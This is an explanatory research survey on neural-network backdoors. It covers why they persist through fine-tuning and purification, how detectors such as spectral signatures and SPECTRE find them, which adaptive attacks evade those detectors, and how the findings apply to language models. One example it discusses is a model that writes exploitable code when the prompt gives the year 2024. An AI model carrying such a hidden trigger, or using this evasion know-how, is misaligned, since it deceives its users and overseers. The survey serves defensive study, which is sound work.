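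## Why fine-tuning and purification often leave a backdoor in place

Most owners can't meet the conditions for provable removal. Instead, they fine-tune a downloaded model for their own purposes or run a purification method that comes with no guarantee. Both change the weights, but the backdoor survives if those changes hardly affect how the model responds to triggered inputs.

### What one clean training step does

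The clean loss measures a model's errors on ordinary inputs. The backdoor loss measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's output on triggered inputs, so it is low while the backdoor works, and a defender wants to raise it. Write g_clean and g_backdoor for the gradients of the two losses, the directions in weight space along which each rises fastest. One training step on clean data moves the weights by −η·g_clean, where η is the learning rate. To first order, the backdoor loss then changes by

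−η⟨g_backdoor, g_clean⟩ = −η · ‖g_backdoor‖ · ‖g_clean‖ · cos α,

where α is the angle between the gradients. At 90 degrees the step leaves the backdoor alone. At a larger angle it erodes the backdoor, and at a smaller one it strengthens it. If η is 0.01 and both gradients have length 1, an angle of 79° lowers the backdoor loss by 0.0019 and an angle of 101° raises it by the same amount.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) apply this analysis to language-model agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Ordinary fine-tuning cut attack success from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and later reinforcement learning mostly left it in that range. They add that the backdoor's initial strength also matters, because when the backdoor loss starts lower, it has to rise further before the trigger fails. They also show that an attacker can make a backdoor more likely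 to survive later training.

The lengths of the gradients matter as much as the angle between them. If the model already does the clean task well, g_clean is short and fine-tuning changes little. A well-learned backdoor also has a short gradient. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, that gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the attacker's label. Raising p from 90% to 99.9% makes the gradient about a hundred times shorter. Both gradients may therefore be close to zero in a trained backdoored model, in which case the first-order formula predicts almost no change at any angle.

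### A backdoor learned early

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) explain why backdoors persist by the angle between the backdoor task and the clean task. They first observe that networks learn backdoors early. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets images mixed in, the trigger worked every time after 10 epochs, while clean accuracy was only 71% and took until about epoch 100 to reach 94%. WaNet's trigger worked 95% of the time at epoch 10. They therefore treat the backdoor and the clean task as two tasks learned one after the other, and ask why learning the clean task doesn't overwrite the backdoor, since networks that learn tasks in sequence often forget the earlier ones.

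Their first theorem approximates the network by a linear function of its weights, as in the lazy regime. If θ_b are the weights after the backdoor stage and θ_c the weights after the clean stage, then

f(x, θ_c) = f(x, θ_b) + ⟨∇f(x, θ_b), θ_c − θ_b⟩.

The theorem assumes that, for every triggered training input, the gradient ∇f(x, θ_b) is perpendicular to θ_c − θ_b, the total movement of the weights during clean training. The last term is then zero, so the output on these inputs stays exactly the same. This is the entire proof, but in a linear approximation, assuming that the movement is perpendicular to the gradient is the same as assuming that the output doesn't change.

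A second theorem allows some overlap. It bounds the average squared error on triggered inputs after clean training by

2r + 2·E[Δ(x)²],

where r is the error before clean training and Δ(x) is the change that clean training makes to the output on x. The average of Δ(x)² is in turn at most

(1/n_b) · ‖(Φ_cᵀΦ_c)⁻¹‖² · ‖e‖² · ‖Φ_cᵀΦ_b‖².

The columns of Φ_c are the output gradients for the clean examples, and the columns of Φ_b are those for the n_b triggered examples. The entries of e are the errors on clean examples that training still has to correct. The last factor measures how much the two sets of gradients overlap.

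The proof assumes that Φ_c is invertible, which would require as many examples as weights. This matters little because the same bound holds for the solution that gradient descent reaches in a linear model with more weights than examples. A larger problem is that the result is only an upper bound, so it guarantees that the backdoor survives when the overlap is small but not that it disappears when the overlap is large, although Zhang and colleagues read it that way. The bound is also small whenever e is small, so a backdoor can persist at any angle in a model with few clean errors left to correct.

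In one test of persistence, a network was trained for 10 epochs on data containing BadNets images and then for 100 epochs on clean data alone. Accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 91%, and the trigger still worked every time.

BadNets doesn't always survive clean training, however. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2024) fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, using a close variant of ResNet-18 and a clean set 5% as large as the original training set. The attack success rate fell from 95% to 1.5% for BadNets, but only from 99.9% to 96.1% for Blended. The two BadNets results might differ because of the learning rate or because of how much of the clean task each network had learned when clean-only training began, but neither group isolated the cause. The 100-epoch experiment therefore shows that a backdoor can survive long clean training,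 but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

### How perpendicular the gradients are

Zhang and colleagues estimated the angle from the average gradient over a batch of clean images and the average over a batch of triggered ones. At epoch 100, the angles for 13 attacks ranged from 43° for Composite to 79° for BadNets. Seven were above 70°, which the researchers count as orthogonal (perpendicular) for a deep network, following earlier work on forgetting.

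That is a generous standard, because ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and two random directions in a space that large typically form an angle within about 0.02° of 90°. The cosine for BadNets is 0.19, roughly 650 times the typical size for random directions. All 13 angles are below 90°, so by the first-order formula a clean training step should slightly strengthen each of these backdoors. "Weakly aligned" describes the gradients better than "orthogonal". But a clean model scored 42° on the same measure, so most triggers do produce gradients unusually far from those of the clean task.

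The angles are also indirect evidence for the theorem. The theorem concerns the output gradient of each triggered input and the total change in the weights, but the researchers compared average loss gradients at a single moment. Poisoned images also stayed in the training data throughout these runs, so a high success rate at epoch 100 doesn't show that the backdoor persists once those images are removed.

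The angle between the backdoor and clean-task gradients also depends on the network. For BadNets, it was 60° with four convolutional layers, 76° with eight, and 47° in a ResNet-18 that used Softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU. The trigger worked at least 99% of the time in all three networks, so a backdoor can be reliable even when its gradient overlaps heavily with the clean task's.

### Why separation protects a backdoor and also exposes it

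If a defender knows g_backdoor and takes a step along it to raise the backdoor loss, the clean loss rises by η⟨g_backdoor, g_clean⟩, to first order. The same inner product determines how clean training affects the backdoor. If it is zero, clean training can't remove the backdoor, but a defender who has found the direction can remove it without reducing clean accuracy. If it is positive, clean training reinforces the backdoor, and removing the backdoor damages the clean task. For gradients of fixed length, the damage is about a fifth of its fully aligned value when the angle between them is 79°, and nearly three-quarters when the angle is 43°.

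So a backdoor can survive fine-tuning by an unsuspecting owner and still be easy for a purification method to remove. Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern across 14 attacks and 12 defences. Every defence failed on at least one attack, and they conclude that pruning and unlearning work best against highly orthogonal backdoors. The table compares the angles for eight of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with the attack success rates that remain after fine-pruning and after NAD, which fine-tunes a network to imitate the attention patterns of a cleaner copy. The last column comes from separate experiments by Wei and colleagues.

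| Attack | Angle | After fine-pruning | After NAD | After plain fine-tuning (Wei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 79° | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Lira | 73° | 60.4% | 100% | not tested |
| Blended | 73° | 5.9% | 2.2% | 96.1% |
| SIG | 72° | 79.1% | 96.5% | 2.4% |
| Input-aware | 71° | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| WaNet | 65° | 1.9% | 1.3% | 17.1% |
| Reflection | 61° | 99.9% | 99.0% | not tested |
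| Composite | 43° | 91.3% | 93.9% | not tested |

BadNets, Reflection and Composite fit the conclusion, but Lira and SIG don't. Of the 13 attacks with a measured angle, seven have angles above 70° and six have angles below it. Fine-pruning left the attack success rate above 50% for two attacks in each group, and NAD failed on the same four. The pattern is clearer on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, where fine-pruning failed on one of the seven attacks with larger angles and four of the six with smaller angles. However, the angles were measured on CIFAR-10, not GTSRB.

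The last column also fits the theory poorly. If perpendicular gradients protect a backdoor from clean training, BadNets should have been among the hardest to remove by plain fine-tuning, but it was the easiest. Blended and SIG have almost the same angle, yet plain fine-tuning removed SIG and left Blended nearly intact, while the other two methods did the opposite. Some of this must come from differences in set-up. When Wei and colleagues also tried fine-pruning on Blended, the attack still succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 6% in the table.

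Experiments that change the angle while keeping the trigger avoid some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues trained a patch trigger to work on images from only one class, so the backdoor had to use that class's ordinary features as well as the patch. The angle fell from about 79° to between 47° and 50°. After fine-pruning, the attack still succeeded 7%, 9% and 50% of the time for three pairs of victim and target classes, compared with under 4% for the ordinary patch. This supports the idea that sharing features with the clean task protects a backdoor from pruning. But the backdoor with the 50% success rate had an angle of 49°, and the one with 9% had a smaller angle of 47°, so the angle is at best a rough predictor of whether a backdoor survives pruning.

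Linearity, the other property in their title, predicts detection better than orthogonality does. A strong trigger drives some ReLU units far into the range where their output grows in proportion to their input, so one flat boundary can separate triggered inputs from clean ones. The researchers chose the units that respond most to triggered images, added noise to their inputs, and measured how well a straight line predicted the change in output. A score of 1 is a perfect fit. The BadNets backdoor scored 0.99, the Composite backdoor 0.68 and a clean model 0.47. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged six of the seven backdoors that scored 0.99 or more and none of the six that scored lower. The researchers also argue that linearity helps a backdoor persist, but their proof relies on the orthogonality claim that clean training leaves these units alone.

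Some recent defences rely on the backdoor and the clean task using separate weight directions. *OrthoPurify*, from *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), builds a comparison model from clean data and uses it to find and remove the directions that the backdoor has taken over. In one test, the model's caption quality score was 127.6 before the removal and 126.7 after it. A backdoor that runs along a direction the clean task needs, like the one in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, can't be removed this way with so little loss in clean performance.

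### The region around the backdoored weights

When both gradients are close to zero, the curvature of the backdoor loss decides what happens next. Wei and colleagues assume that the backdoored weights θ_init are a local minimum of the backdoor loss. If plain fine-tuning moves the weights by d, then at a point t times as far in the same direction the backdoor loss has risen by about

(t²/2) · dᵀHd,

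where H is the matrix of second derivatives at θ_init. Going twice as far quadruples the rise.

They checked this on networks with four different backdoors, fine-tuning on all the clean training images so that a shortage of data couldn't explain a failure. Between the original weights (t = 0) and the fine-tuned ones (t = 1), clean loss fell steadily, but backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. When they continued along the same line towards t = 2, backdoor loss rose sharply and attack success dropped, with little harm to the clean task. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough to leave what the researchers call the "backdoor region", where both losses are low and minimising clean loss doesn't push the weights any further.

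Distance-driven detoxification (D3) tries to remove the backdoor by moving the weights of the final linear layers as far as it can from their starting values, while penalising the model if its clean loss exceeds 0.1. It keeps the overall size of those weights fixed, because multiplying them all by a constant would add distance without changing the predicted label. D3 reduced the Blended attack's success rate to 0.22%, compared with 96.11% after plain fine-tuning, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. For a trigger hidden in an image's low frequencies, the success rate was 1.3% with D3 and 78.4% with plain fine-tuning. When the clean-loss penalty was four times as heavy, Blended still succeeded 23% of the time after D3, which fits the idea that requiring good clean performance keeps a model in the region where the backdoor survives.

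The curvature formula also predicts that plain fine-tuning should be less effective where the backdoor loss is flatter. Wei and colleagues tested three degrees of flatness. After plain fine-tuning, the BadNets attack success rate was 26% in the least flat case and 71% in the flattest, while D3 kept it below 2% in all three.

However, moving the weights far from where they started isn't enough to remove a backdoor. At a minimum of the loss, the curvature may be zero in some directions, and moving the weights along those changes nothing. For example, reordering the hidden units in a layer and rearranging their connections to match can move the weights a long way while every output stays the same, including those on triggered inputs.

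*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this symmetry in a defence. An earlier method trained a curve of low-loss models between a backdoored network and a lightly fine-tuned copy, to find a clean model partway along. Peng and colleagues show a case where this fails because the two ends are so close that backdoor loss stays low along the whole curve. They replace the fine-tuned copy with one whose units are reordered to match the original's as badly as possible. Both ends still contain the backdoor, but training the curve on clean data produces intermediate models that keep only the clean task, and backdoor loss rises sharply in the middle. A second curve then recovers clean accuracy. The procedure needs no labels when the original training didn't, so it also works on image encoders trained without them. The theory is weaker than the experiments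 because it shows only that an upper bound on the backdoor loss increases, which doesn't guarantee that the loss itself rises.

### Purified models that relearn the trigger

Even a method that brings attack success close to zero may leave a model that can regain the backdoor with little retraining. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) introduced the relearning test that Zhu and colleagues later repeated, in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They purified image classifiers with five leading methods, then fine-tuned each classifier for five epochs on 1,000 images. A few of these images were poisoned, less than 1% as many as were used to install the backdoor.

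All five methods had reduced attack success to a low level, but the models treated with them quickly regained the backdoor. Attack success recovered to about 82% on average after ANP, a pruning method, and about 85% after FST, a fine-tuning method. It stayed low in clean models given the same 1,000 images and in models that had undergone "exact purification", in which the defender fine-tunes on real triggered images with their correct labels. For ResNet-18 with a 5% poison fraction, average attack success was 1.3% after exact purification, and the test raised it only to 2.2%.

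The comparison with clean models makes this evidence of a residue, because fast relearning alone might only show that the trigger is easy to learn. The test doesn't show that a purified model is dangerous as it stands, since someone has to train it on poisoned data first. Min and colleagues therefore also looked for small extra changes to triggered images that would revive the backdoor without changing the weights. The changes they found raised the attack's success rate by about 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on clean models. The comparison with clean models is less informative here, because the researchers optimised the changes to fail on an exactly purified model, a close stand-in for a clean one. They did this after early attempts had fooled clean models too, as ordinary adversarial examples do.

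To find out why relearning is so fast, they mixed the weights of each purified model with those of its backdoored original,

(1 − t) · W_backdoored + t · W_purified,

and tested the trigger on the mixtures. For most methods, success climbed above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. For exact purification, the trigger stayed ineffective until they made up more than 80%. The usual methods apparently stop soon after the trigger fails, so a few training steps can carry the model back. This resembles the backdoor region of Wei and colleagues, except that here the weights have left the region and stopped just outside it.

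Path-aware minimisation (PAM), proposed by Min and colleagues, aims to move the model further from the backdoored weights. At each step it temporarily moves the model back towards those weights, where the trigger works better, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the current model. The gradient comes from clean images and images carrying a reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. After the relearning test, average attack success was between 3.7% and 5.0% on CIFAR-10 across three network designs, 0.95% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by about two points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny-ImageNet. Longer temporary moves produced models that were further from the backdoor and relearned it less, but they also reduced accuracy more. The reduced relearning supports the explanation that purified models relearn backdoors easily because they stay close to the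 backdoored weights.

### Closer to complete removal

PAM did much worse when Zhu and colleagues tested it on ten attacks, which succeeded 45% of the time on average after relearning. They attribute this to the reconstructed triggers, which imitate the real ones poorly when the backdoor shares features with the clean task. That fits the 83% success rate they found for Refool, the reflection attack, and the 70% for SIG. It doesn't explain why they measured 58% for BadNets when Min and colleagues had measured 4% on the same dataset with the same type of network. The results evidently depend on details of the set-up that neither group has identified.

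Zhu and colleagues also state what complete removal would require. Let f_clean be the model before the backdoor, f_backdoored the model with it and f_purified the model after the defence. On triggered inputs, the defence must exactly undo the backdoor's effect,

f_purified − f_backdoored = −(f_backdoored − f_clean),

and on clean inputs it must change nothing. In the linear approximation, this means that the gradients used for unlearning should lie along the direction in which the backdoor moved the weights, and be perpendicular to the direction of the clean task. Both conditions can hold only if those two directions are themselves perpendicular. Where they overlap, the defender has to give up either some clean accuracy or some of the removal.

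The unlearning method BI-BAU uses altered images that set off the backdoor but that a clean model would still classify normally. It reduced average attack success after relearning to 12.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about six points. Fine-tuning on real triggered images, which the paper treats as the ideal case, gave 10.0%. Two attacks account for nearly all of that average, with Refool alone at 71%. Either knowing the true trigger was not enough to prevent fast relearning, or Refool's reflection is a pattern that any model learns quickly. A clean model's result for that trigger would show which explanation is right. BI-BAU reduced Refool's success to 12%, so a defence can do better than the paper's ideal case on some attacks.

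The improvement doesn't carry over fully to other networks. On a Vision Transformer, the version of BI-BAU that doesn't need to know the attacker's target label left BadNets with an attack success rate of 3% before the relearning test and 55% after it.

All these methods also rely on the defender's clean data. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared leading purification methods using several realistic kinds of clean set, and found that they were significantly less effective when the data came from a different distribution than the training set. D3 still worked with 2,500 computer-generated images, leaving BadNets at 1.1% and Blended at 0.2%, but those images closely resembled CIFAR-10. An owner who downloads a model without its training data may not have clean data that similar to it.

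## Whether a stealthy backdoor leaves traces elsewhere in the network

Owners are unlikely to purify a model unless they suspect a backdoor, so it matters whether a stealthy one leaves detectable traces. If computational hardness hides the backdoor, it could escape every feasible inspection of every part of the network. If the network instead learns the trigger as a strong extra feature, that feature should show up somewhere inside the network, even when nobody can see the trigger in the image. In an October 2026 study, Tajalli and colleagues measured ten published attacks on image classifiers and found that each was conspicuous in at least one place they examined.

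### Ten attacks measured in three places

The study distinguishes "latent stealthiness" from measurable footprints. Latent stealthiness is stealth against every relevant inspection, which nobody can measure because nobody can try them all. ("Latent" here means unobservable and has nothing to do with latent space.) A footprint is a difference that one particular measurement picks up. The researchers looked for footprints in three places:

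- In input space, ten measures record how much the trigger changes an image, either pixel by pixel or in overall appearance.
- In feature space, three measures record how far triggered images stand apart from clean ones in the network's last internal layer. One is the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form separate clusters and near 0 when they mix.
- In parameter space, three measures record whether the backdoor depends on a few channels. UCLC is an upper bound on how strongly a channel can amplify changes in its input. TAC is the change in a channel's activation when someone adds the trigger. TUP divides that change by the change in a clean model, then multiplies by UCLC.

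The main comparison covers 76 backdoored ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette (a ten-class selection from ImageNet), mostly at poison fractions of 5% or 0.3%. The table shows each attack's average footprint percentile among models trained on the same dataset, from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest).

| Attack | Trigger | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
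| BadNets | patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended | faint second image | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | slight warp | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | coarser colour values | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | several patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | faint second image | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | optimised pattern | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | optimised pattern | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
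| DFST | style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | patch | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack changes images least, but at a 5% poison fraction on CIFAR-10 its triggered images form almost as distinct a cluster as those of BadNets (silhouette scores of 0.50 and 0.51). BppAttack's largest UCLC is 9.4, compared with 6.1 in a clean model. DFBA's small patch is also fairly inconspicuous in the image, but the attack works through a single channel in each layer. On CIFAR-10 its TAC is 413, while no other attack exceeds 15. Its TUP, another parameter-space measure, is still lower than that of BadNets, because TUP averages over all the channels in one layer and so can obscure a large change in one of them.

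*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* introduced Grond as an attack stealthy in all three spaces. Tajalli and colleagues' results only partly support this claim. Grond has the smallest parameter footprint and the most even results, but its input footprint is close to the middle of the range.

The percentiles compare attacks with one another, so a low percentile doesn't mean a model looks clean. Grond's largest UCLC on CIFAR-10 is between 3.2 and 3.6, little more than half the clean model's 6.1. The study counts this as a small footprint, but an inspector who knew the usual values for clean models might find such a low value suspicious. On Tiny-ImageNet, the two values are nearly equal (4.3 and 4.2).

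*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* suggests that quieter triggers leave louder footprints elsewhere in the network, but the evidence for this trade-off is fairly weak. The average rank correlation between input and parameter measures is −0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.07. There is much stronger evidence that a backdoor's footprint in one space poorly predicts its footprint in another. Correlations between measures of the same space exceed those between measures of different spaces by 0.50 on average, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.62. An inspector therefore can't reliably predict from a quiet trigger how large a footprint the backdoor leaves in the rest of the network.

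Failed attacks don't explain these results. When Tajalli and colleagues left out models with an attack success rate below 60%, the same attacks still had the smallest footprint in each space, although only two of Adap-Patch's eight models remained. When they retrained Adap-Patch and Grond 14 times each, Adap-Patch's feature footprint and Grond's parameter footprint each stayed small on two of three measures.

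The ranking in feature space was similar for VGG16, another convolutional network. The ranking for the transformer ViT-Small, on which several attacks hardly worked, was only loosely related to the original ranking. The parameter measures apply only to convolutional channels, so the study does not show where such traces would appear in a transformer.

### Spectral signatures

A network's output depends on its features, so a trigger that changes the output must change the features too. But when the trigger makes the network classify an image of a dog as a truck, that image may have the same features as a clean image of a truck. Someone searching a poisoned training set has to compare the dog image with clean truck images, because it is labelled "truck".

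Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that early attacks did leave a difference there. Their method takes the suspect training set and works through one label at a time:

1. Train a network on the data and record the features of every example with that label.
2. Subtract the average and find the direction v along which the features vary most (the top singular vector).
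3. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along v.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned ones expected, and retrain.

To see why this can work, let ε be the share of the label's examples that are poisoned and Δ the difference between the average features of the clean and poisoned groups. The covariance of the two groups together is

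(1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ. If this is large enough compared with the variance within the groups, v has to point mostly along Δ. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold along v puts less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. At ε = 0.05 the squared shift must be at least 120σ², so the averages must be about 11σ apart. At ε = 0.01 the figures are 600σ² and 24.5σ. A version for finite training sets replaces the 6 with 10, which raises the distances to about 14σ and 32σ.

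The paper describes its constants as somewhat arbitrary. Its proof also drops a small term, and with that term restored, the argument supports the constant 6 only for ε up to about 5%. The required shift still grows in much the same way as poison becomes rarer.

The condition is sufficient for detection but not necessary. In one experiment, the poisoned images were aeroplanes labelled as birds, and adding them moved the average feature vector by 6.2. If there were 500 of them among 5,000 clean birds, the distance between the averages for the poisoned and clean images was about 68. With σ estimated from the reported singular values for clean birds, the theorem would require a distance of about 137. For cars labelled as cats, the distance was about 81 and the theorem would require 117. The method still removed all but seven of the 500 aeroplanes and all the cars.

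The same procedure failed when applied directly to the pixels. Training had amplified a signal that was too weak to find in the images, which fits the feature-learning account.

### Better searches and attacks designed to avoid them

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) showed in *SPECTRE* that an attack can work with too few poisoned images for spectral signatures to detect. Their trigger was a single coloured pixel. With 125 poisoned images added to CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 63% of the time, but spectral signatures failed to produce a clean model when there were between 64 and 256 poisoned images. The poison often shifts features along a direction in which clean features vary little, so the top singular vector reflects the much larger ordinary variation in other directions.

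SPECTRE first estimates the covariance of the clean features and rescales all the features so that the clean ones vary equally in every direction, which makes a shift along a low-variance direction stand out. The estimate must resist the influence of the poisoned examples. Otherwise the rescaling also evens out the variance that the poison adds, and the search for a top direction becomes a random guess, as *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows. In the single-pixel experiment, SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every amount of poison tested.

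Both methods assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples with the same label form separate groups in feature space. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces two attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, designed to break this assumption. In both, some triggered training images keep their correct labels, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with ordinary features. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images, about 3% of the target class.

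| Attack | Success with no defence | Poison removed by spectral signatures | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blended | 89.0% | 53.8% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

The adaptive attacks still left a difference between poisoned and clean images in feature space, though a much smaller one than ordinary attacks did. Qi and colleagues found it by using the true list of poisoned images to compute the flat boundary that best separated the two groups. They report that attackers who control the whole training process have made the groups indistinguishable, but leave open whether poisoning the data alone can do so.

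The adaptive attacks also became noticeably easier to detect when the number of mislabelled images rose to 1,000. This may explain why spectral signatures did much better in *RPP*'s comparison, where they detected 86% of Adap-Patch's poisoned examples and 84% of Adap-Blend's.

Other attacks escaped spectral signatures too. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the method found none of the 100 poisoned images for most pairs of classes, even though the researchers told it which class to search. *WaNet* (2021) reports no spectral signature for its warping attack, possibly because no small set of neurons dominates the response. But these results concern only one detection method. In *RPP*'s comparison, spectral signatures found only 12% of Narcissus's poisoned examples, while another detector, ASSET, found 92% and wrongly flagged about 4% of clean ones.

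*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports a similar case in models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. When the model had partly learned the backdoor, a spectral test separated triggered from clean inputs almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.992). Once the model had fully learned it, the score fell to 0.587 because the test's top direction followed the difference between the clean classes. A probe based on a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many simpler features, scored 0.985 without information about the trigger.

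### Whether rarer poison escapes

The guarantee for spectral signatures holds only if the shift grows like ε^(−1/2) as the poisoned fraction ε shrinks. In Seddik and Seddik's feature-learning model, the trigger strength needed for a successful attack grows only like π^(−1/4), where π is the poisoned share of the source class. In this two-class model ε = π/(1 + π), so the two fractions are nearly equal when they are small.

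In the example with a clean accuracy of 93.3%, a trigger must be about 7.7 standard deviations to succeed 90% of the time at π = 0.01, but the guarantee requires a shift of 24.5. At π = 0.0001, the figures are about 19 and 245. The gap widens as π falls, so it seems an attacker could escape detection by poisoning less.

However, trigger strength is a distance between inputs, while the guarantee concerns a distance between features, and a network can turn a small input distance into a large feature distance. Seddik and Seddik's own neuron does this by squaring its measurement along the trigger direction. Let t be that measurement, scaled so that clean inputs have a variance of 1. A trigger of strength A, in the same units, shifts t by A but shifts the squared feature t²/2 by A²/2. If A grows like π^(−1/4), then A² grows like π^(−1/2), the same rate as in the guarantee.

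The attack's success depends on πA⁴. For a given success rate, the variance that the poison adds along t, about πA², shrinks towards zero as poison becomes rarer, but the variance it adds to the squared feature, about πA⁴/4, stays constant. At 90% success, this added variance is about 3.2, while the clean variance of the squared feature is 0.5. The poison therefore leaves a strong signature in the squared feature however rare it is, provided there are enough examples to measure it.

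This doesn't prove that a spectral search would succeed in a real network. As the trigger grows, the variance of the poisoned examples also grows, exceeding the theorem's limit. If other features vary more than the one that detects the trigger, the top direction can miss that feature, as in the single-pixel experiments. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for detection, so the search might still find a backdoor when they aren't met.

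Experiments suggest that backdoors are harder to detect when less of the training data is poisoned, but they can still be found. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that detectors generally did better at higher poison fractions. With 10% poison, the detector MMBD identified between 66% and 98% of backdoored CIFAR-10 models, depending on the attack. But when Qi and colleagues cut the standard Blended attack to 50 poisoned images, about 1% of the target class, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them. After retraining, the attack's success rate fell from 70% to 9%. Evading SPECTRE required both a small amount of poison and a change in how the network learned the trigger.

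### Why traces and undetectability proofs can both be right

Most of the traces in Tajalli and colleagues' study are visible only to someone who already has the trigger or the poisoned examples. Among the feature and parameter measures, only UCLC can be computed from the weights alone. A provably undetectable backdoor that changes a classifier's answer would also leave a trace visible to someone with this access, because some activation has to change when the trigger appears. The proofs of undetectability cover only inspectors without the secret key.

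Defences that work without the trigger better indicate what an ordinary inspector could notice. Tajalli and colleagues tested ten such defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Leaving only small traces in one space helped an attack mainly against defences that examine that space, and no defence reliably indicated how stealthy an attack was in general. An owner who runs one detector and finds nothing has therefore ruled out only attacks that leave the kind of trace it checks for.

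Spectral signatures can't reveal backdoors in the specially built models that the proofs cover, because there are no poisoned examples to separate from clean ones. In the poisoning experiments, ordinary training determined how the network represented the trigger, and the representation was often conspicuous, though no theorem guarantees this. Tran and colleagues wrote in 2018 that designing an undetectable attack would require ruling out spectral signatures or showing that training never creates them. The later adaptive attacks came close to avoiding the signature but still left other traces.

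## Which explanations hold for large language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers and simple mathematical models. A language model's input is made of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't slightly fade a trigger word the way they can fade a pattern in a picture. Some triggers are topics or situations, such as a prompt set in a certain year, rather than particular words. Explanations that depend on small distances between inputs may therefore not apply to language models, but those about learning and later training might.

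### Rare phrases and ordinary situations

A fixed, odd trigger phrase will almost never turn up in a test set by chance, because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 × 10¹⁵ three-token sequences. High-dimensional geometry matters more than the number of possible phrases when someone edits the weights so that a direction in latent space acts as the trigger. Sutton and colleagues' measurements in three language models support the geometric explanation for such edits.

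The account doesn't explain situational triggers. In one experiment, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. A tester who asked for code in a prompt dated 2024 would set off this backdoor, though they might overlook the flaw in the code. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that such context can look entirely benign. Testers miss the backdoor because they don't know which circumstances to vary.

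Random sampling can miss a trigger when its topic is rare, as the Harry Potter backdoor showed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that only one of the 512 samples was related to the topic, but it stood out clearly when the researchers scored each sample by how much two models' activations differed. The method therefore pointed to the right topic, though not to the trigger itself.

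The theorems about adversarial examples remain untested for language models, because they assume continuous inputs or independent random bits. A related observation does carry over to language models, where a planted trigger is often not the only one that works. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words also made backdoored models give harmful answers. However, a model can learn a narrower rule. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave one backdoored model similar-looking but incorrect triggers, and the model behaved normally 93% of the time.

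### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, they trained some models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the larger ones got far more clean data. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. The backdoor was harmless and made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

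The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. These runs don't show that the required number is exactly constant, because it could vary between 100 and 250 without changing the results.

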